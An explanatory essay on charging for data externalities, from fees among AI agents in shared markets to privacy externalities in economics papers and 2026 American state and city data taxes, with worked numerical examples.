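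Better learning by the agents can't replace a charge. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes this point about traffic, where drivers who each learn the best route for themselves still do worse than a central planner could. Their incentives cause the gap, so a toll can close it where a better learning algorithm can't. Likewise, the three firms do badly without a fee even though they know their values perfectly.

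Some recent designs calculate a charge for each agent directly. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), a planner pays each agent according to how much a small change in its output would help the group. Suppose two agents should produce 10 units together, currently produce 7, and the group's loss is the square of the shortfall. The planner pays 6 per extra unit, which is the rate at which the loss falls. An agent with a marginal cost of 3 therefore produces more. The planner doesn't need to know that cost, but it does need an exact formula for the group's loss, which a data platform would not have.

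*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Clarke's payments for language-model agents that compete for selection by a platform. The payments rely on the agents' own reports, so the platform doesn't need to know the harm in advance. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) is closer to Coase. Its agents offer compensation to those they harm, ask for payment from those they help, and negotiate the amounts.

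*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Pigouvian tax for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. One example is a "dynamic data ingestion fee" for agents that pollute a shared database. The database is non-rival, so one bad entry can mislead every agent that reads it. The right fee would depend on how many agents will rely on the entry, and the operator would have to estimate that number before any agent had read it.

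## Charging for harm to the people the data describe

Fees among rival buyers don't help the people whose records are for sale. Some of those people agreed to the sale and got something in return, but a record also reveals facts about people who had no part in the sale. A company can learn a good deal about one sister from the other's DNA test, and one shopper's purchase history helps a retailer predict what similar shoppers will pay. Economists call this effect on other people a privacy externality, or data externality. It arises on the supply side of the market, when someone hands over data.

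### Two users with similar data

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show that this externality can make personal data almost free, even if people value their privacy highly. In their example, a platform wants to predict the tastes of two users. Complete knowledge of one user counts as one unit of "leaked information", and each unit is worth 1 to the platform. User 1 loses 0.5 for each unit that the platform learns about them, and user 2 loses v. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

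Suppose v is 5, and the users are so alike that either one's data reveal nearly everything about the other. User 1 would sell for 0.5, which the platform is willing to pay. The platform then knows nearly everything about user 2 as well. Refusing to sell would no longer protect user 2's privacy, so user 2 accepts a price close to zero. But user 2's data also reveal user 1's tastes, so user 1 has no reason to hold out for 0.5 either, and the platform gets both users' data for almost nothing.

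The platform gains 2 and the users lose 5.5, for a total of −3.5, compared with 0 if neither had sold. For any v, the total in this example is 1.5 − v, so the sale is efficient if v is below 1.5, and the loss grows without limit as v rises. Anyone who looked only at the prices would wrongly conclude that neither user cares about privacy.

The price falls less if the data are noisy. In the formal model, random error in each user's data can vary as much as the trait itself. In that case, a user who sells alone reveals half a unit of information about themselves and asks for v/2. If an identical user is also selling, the platform already has half a unit, and the second record raises this to two thirds, so the price is v/6.

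Two users can end up selling when both would rather keep their data private. Suppose each loses 3 per unit. A user who expected to be the only seller would ask for 1.5, but the platform would refuse because one record is worth only 1 to it. But if each expects the other to sell, each will accept 0.5. The platform then pays 1 in total and gains 1.33, while each user receives 0.5 and loses 2. If both refused the offer, neither would gain by accepting it alone, so that outcome is stable too. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer users to the outcome it prefers.

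Whether the market is efficient depends on the people who value their privacy more than the platform values the information. The market is efficient if these people's data are unrelated to anyone else's. If their data are related to those of people who sell readily, the market is inefficient when these privacy-conscious people value their privacy highly enough. If their data are related only to one another's, the market is inefficient when their valuations are moderately high, because the platform can then buy from them profitably.

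Even a weak relationship between users' data can make the market harmful. Suppose half the users lose 0.9 per unit of information about them, for a net gain of 0.1, and the other half lose 5, for a net loss of 4. If the first group's data reveal one fortieth as much about the second group as about the first, the losses cancel the gains. If they reveal any more than that, closing the market would raise welfare. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

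### Personal taxes and filtered data

A separate Pigouvian tax on each user's data would produce the best outcome. When v is 5, the tax would be 5 on user 1's data, which harm user 2, and 0.5 on user 2's data. Buying from user 1 would then cost the platform 5.5 for information worth 2, so it would buy nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues consider such taxes impractical because the authority would have to know how much each person values privacy and how everyone's data are related.

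The authority also could not work out the taxes from the existing market, because both users have already sold their data. Deleting one user's data would leave the platform knowing just as much about the other, so the marginal harm appears to be zero, just as smoke appears to do no harm to a laundry that has already closed.

A uniform tax is easier to collect. If the market does more harm than good, a tax high enough to close it is an improvement. Otherwise a uniform tax is not guaranteed to help, because it may also prevent useful sales.

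Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a scheme they call de-correlation. A trusted mediator collects everyone's data and strips the records for sale of any information that would help predict people who did not sell. Refusing to sell then protects a user's privacy, so the platform has to compensate sellers for their whole loss, and total surplus cannot be negative.

The claim that the filter leaves the information about sellers intact can't be true in general. If two people's traits have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of the variation in one is unrelated to the other, and a filtered record can reveal no more than that. For two nearly identical users, the filter would leave almost nothing useful. The mediator would also need to hold the data of the people who refused to share them.

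### Why large datasets are cheap

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) explains why data get cheaper as a platform grows. In the paper's model, an intermediary buys data on what consumers would pay for a product and sells the data to the producer, which uses them to set prices. The intermediary has to compensate each consumer only for the difference their own record makes, given everyone else's.

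Suppose willingness to pay is normally distributed, consumers know their own, and half of its variation is common to all of them. The intermediary removes names from the records, which Bergemann and colleagues show is more profitable when consumers are alike. Their formulas then give these amounts:

| Consumers | Producer pays | Consumers' total loss before compensation | Consumers' total compensation | Intermediary's profit |
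|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.06 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 12.63 | 18.94 | 0.38 | 12.25 |
| 1,000 | 125.13 | 187.69 | 0.38 | 124.75 |

A thousand consumers split the same total compensation as ten, because each extra record adds little information to the others. The trade lowers welfare at every group size in the table, since consumers lose more than the producer pays.

The externality can also be positive. For example, patients may have different needs for a treatment but share the same mistaken view of its risks. Other patients' data then help each patient correct the mistake, and an intermediary may be unable to profit from collecting the data. A tax on these data would discourage collection that is already too low.

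### A charge for each bit

An authority that wanted to charge for privacy harm would need some way to measure what a record reveals. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Intersectional Data and the Social Cost of Digital Extraction*, proposes the rule

V(X) = c + λ × I(X; S).

V(X) is the price of access to a piece of data X, and c is the cost of producing or processing it. S is the person's protected profile, a combination of traits such as race, gender and disability. I(X; S) is the mutual information between the data and the profile, and λ is the charge per unit of information.

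Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about S:

I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X).

Here H(S) is the uncertainty, or entropy, before anyone sees the data, and H(S | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the possible profiles have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

A yes-or-no trait at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a fitness app's data predict the trait correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the answer is yes or no. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the data carry about 0.53 bits of information about it. With a λ of 2, the surcharge is 2 × 0.53 = 1.06.

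| How often the data are right | Bits | Surcharge when λ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

The rule uses the whole profile because data can reveal a combination of traits without revealing any one of them. Suppose a person has two independent yes-or-no traits, each with a 50% chance of being yes. A record that shows only whether the two traits match carries 1 bit of information about the pair but none about either trait alone.

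### Bits and harm

The number of bits is a poor guide to harm. Suppose 1 percent of people have an illness. A record that reveals with certainty whether someone has it carries only 0.08 bits on average, because most people's status was already easy to guess. The surcharge is 0.16, compared with 2 for revealing a trait that half the population has. For a person who has the illness, the record carries 6.6 bits, but mutual information averages this with the tiny amounts for everyone else. The surcharge can therefore be lowest for exposing small minorities, although Garrido-Merchán proposes it mainly to protect vulnerable groups.

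The harm also depends on how the buyer uses the data. An employer could use the same 0.53 bits to offer a wheelchair ramp or to reject an applicant. Garrido-Merchán suggests that later versions could set different surcharges for different uses.

Garrido-Merchán treats λ as a political choice that no formula can settle. This weakens the claim that the surcharge makes the market efficient, because efficiency requires λ to equal the marginal harm per bit. If voters choose some other figure, the surcharge may still be a reasonable policy, but it is not a Pigouvian tax.

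The formula also counts only what a record reveals about its own subject. To cover the privacy externality, the charge would have to count what the record reveals about other people too. If the fitness data also predict a sibling's trait correctly 75 percent of the time, they carry another 0.19 bits, and the surcharge rises to 1.44.

Another difficulty is that the information a record adds depends on what the buyer already has. Suppose a buyer holds a signal that is right 90 percent of the time and buys a second, equally accurate signal whose errors are independent of the first's. Together they carry 0.74 bits, so the second adds only 0.21 bits, whereas an exact copy of the first would add none. The surcharge for the second signal should therefore be 0.42 instead of 1.06.

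Two datasets can also do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does alone. A file of diagnoses under code numbers may reveal nothing about any named person, and neither does a list that matches the code numbers to names. Priced separately, each carries a surcharge of zero, but a buyer with both knows the diagnosis of everyone in the file. Garrido-Merchán requires charges to add up only across independent disclosures, so the rule allows for such cases in principle, but the authority would have to know what data each buyer already holds. Garrido-Merchán accepts that the measurement would need strong audit powers and that firms might manipulate it.

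Because data can be copied and sold repeatedly, it is unclear how often to charge. A seller who supplies ten buyers would owe 10.60 if the surcharge applied to every sale, but 1.06 if it applied once. Pricing access suggests charging for every sale, which makes sense if the buyers are ten employers who could each turn the person down. If the harm is mainly that a secret gets out, the first few sales cause most of it, and ten full charges would be too many. A single charge when the platform first collects the data would discourage collection, but it would give the seller no reason to refuse the tenth buyer.

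### Customers who gain from someone else's record

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people never like the platform to know more about them. But if a firm uses data to set prices, some people pay less. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies a retailer that tells an insurer about one of its customers, and finds that the disclosure hurts some similar customers and helps others.

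In Sun's example, a policy is worth either 3 or 1 to each customer. The insurer charges a customer 3 if it thinks the chance that the policy is worth 3 to them is above 1/3, and 1 otherwise. Customers who value the policy at 1 don't buy it at 3, so a sale worth 1 is lost. With probability 1/4, the retailer reveals that its customer is a big spender, which raises the insurer's estimates for similar people. Otherwise, the estimates fall slightly. The table shows what happens to two people who never dealt with the retailer.

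| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a high value, no disclosure | 0.313 | 0.350 |
| Price, no disclosure | 1 | 3 |
| Estimate and price if the retailer reveals a big spender | 0.375, price 3 | 0.413, price 3 |
| Estimate and price otherwise | 0.292, price 1 | 0.329, price 1 |
| Average change in welfare, including the insurer's profit | −0.16 | +0.50 |

The first person sometimes loses a discount, and the second usually gets one. The disclosure raises the total by 0.35, so a tax high enough to stop it would do harm. Because the net harm is negative, a charge equal to it would be a subsidy. With four people like the first for every one like the second, the total would be −0.12, and stopping the disclosure would help overall, though it would still hurt people like the second. A uniform tax charges both groups the same rate, but the correct charges for them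 have opposite signs. This is a harder problem than charging one rate to people who do unequal amounts of harm.

A surcharge per bit would do no better, since the disclosure carries information about both people. In this model, a disclosure harms someone only if it moves the insurer's estimate across the threshold, and the harm is greatest for people whose estimates end up just past it.

Sun proposes letting each customer refuse the use of someone else's record in setting their own price. The first person would refuse and the second would agree, for a gain of 0.50, compared with 0.35 with no rule and 0 under a ban. Customers need to know only whether they expect to gain. The law would have to make the insurer honor a refusal, because the insurer profits from the information even when the customer loses. If two insurers with identical costs competed on price, neither could charge more to customers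 willing to pay more, and the externality would disappear.

### Consumer control compared with a ban

*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) compares three policies for a shop that can sell its customers' records to third parties. Under "data anarchy", the shop can't credibly promise to keep records private, so it sells them all. Under a ban, it sells none. Under a "data market", its promises are enforceable, so it can offer a private version of its product and a cheaper version whose buyers let it sell their records.

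The ranking depends on a measure called the privacy β, which is positive if people who value the product more also lose more from the use of their data. Suppose the least eager buyer values the product at 5 and pays 5. The shop then starts selling data, which harms this buyer by 1, so it cuts the price to 4 to keep the sale. A second buyer values the product at 8 and used to gain 3. If data use harms the second buyer by 2, the gain falls to 2. If the harm is only 0.5, the gain rises to 3.5. The price cut therefore doesn't fully compensate more eager buyers when β is positive, and more than compensates them when β is negative.

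The shop may also change whom it serves. Allowing for this, Dworczak and colleagues reach the following rankings for consumers:

| | β is positive | β is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Data market or ban | Those who value the product less tend to prefer the market, and the rest prefer the ban | The market is at least as good for everyone |
| Data market or anarchy | The market is at least as good for everyone if β is small | Those who value the product less tend to prefer the market, and the rest prefer anarchy |

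The data market often helps people who value the product less, because revenue from data can make it worthwhile to serve them. When β is positive, the data market is at least as good as a ban for everyone only if the private version costs no more than the product would under a ban. A regulator could check this, but only by comparing prices across places or periods with different rules.

The model doesn't include a tax. A high enough tax on each record sold would presumably work like a ban. When β is negative, it would take away discounts that most buyers value more than the privacy they give up.

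The model also considers one consumer at a time, so it leaves out what a record reveals about other people and makes consumer control look better than it would with correlated data. In the two-user example, user 1 had full control and still sold data at user 2's expense. Ownership of data doesn't prevent this either. Sun's proposal offers more protection because it covers the use of other people's records, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a similar right as an alternative to filtering.

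### Data taxes in American states in 2026

Several American states and one large city now tax businesses that collect or use personal data. None of the taxes described here has a rate based on the harm the data cause.

Chicago has charged social media platforms since 1 January 2026. According to Newswav's *This state might start charging a social media fee*, a platform that collects consumer data pays 50 cents a month for each user above 100,000. The article also cites an Ernst & Young projection of $31 million in revenue. Reason's *Illinois Just Adopted a Half-Baked Scheme to Tax Social Media* (2026) reported in June that the tax was in litigation.

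Illinois followed with the first statewide version. Its monthly fee is $0.10 to $0.50 per user, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. The fee applies to platforms that collect data from more than 100,000 Illinois users (PwC, 2026). The governor hoped it would raise $200 million a year. MultiState notes that the fee also faces legal challenges and questions about how to count users.

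A fee per user gives a platform little reason to collect less about each one, because the fee falls only if the platform stops collecting data on some users altogether. A platform that stores an email address and a birthday can owe as much per user as one that infers illnesses and debts. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, makes a similar objection to a New Jersey bill, S 4908, which does not distinguish between types of data. It calls the bill in effect a tax on having many users.

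Utah's new tax on targeted advertising is somewhat closer to the source of the harm. MultiState reports that it focuses on individualised data profiles, partly to avoid a challenge under the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act. A platform might therefore have some reason to use fewer profiles. While the bill was before the legislature, Deseret News (2026) reported that the revenue would have to go to child literacy, youth recreation and volunteering, children's mental health and parks. That spending may make up for some harm, but it doesn't make the tax depend on how much harm each advertiser or platform does.

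Other levies are further from Pigou's rule. TaxProf Blog's *Checking In on Data Taxes and Related Reforms* (2026) lists Maryland's tax on digital advertising, which the state still collects despite continuing litigation, and Washington's extension of its sales tax to some advertising services. New Jersey has introduced annual registration fees of $5,000 to $1.5 million for data brokers, and Kentucky now applies its sales tax to data brokering, according to MultiState. A sales tax rises with the price of the data, but Acemoglu and colleagues' result implies that this price can be lowest where people's data reveal most about one another.

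Many proposals have not become law. A California bill to tax social media companies' advertising receipts and spend the money on young people's mental health stalled in January, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Proposed Digital Ad Tax on Social Media Stalls in California* (2026). The same month, 24 Nebraska senators introduced the Social Media Collection of Consumer Data Tax Act, *Legislative Bill 1025* (2026), which would start in January 2027. A failed 2025 proposal in Minnesota would have charged platforms based on the number of residents whose data they collected. Pluribus News reported that it would have raised about $100 million a year for the state's general fund, and that one sponsor liked the idea of taxing out-of-state companies while lawmakers were trying to close a long-term deficit.
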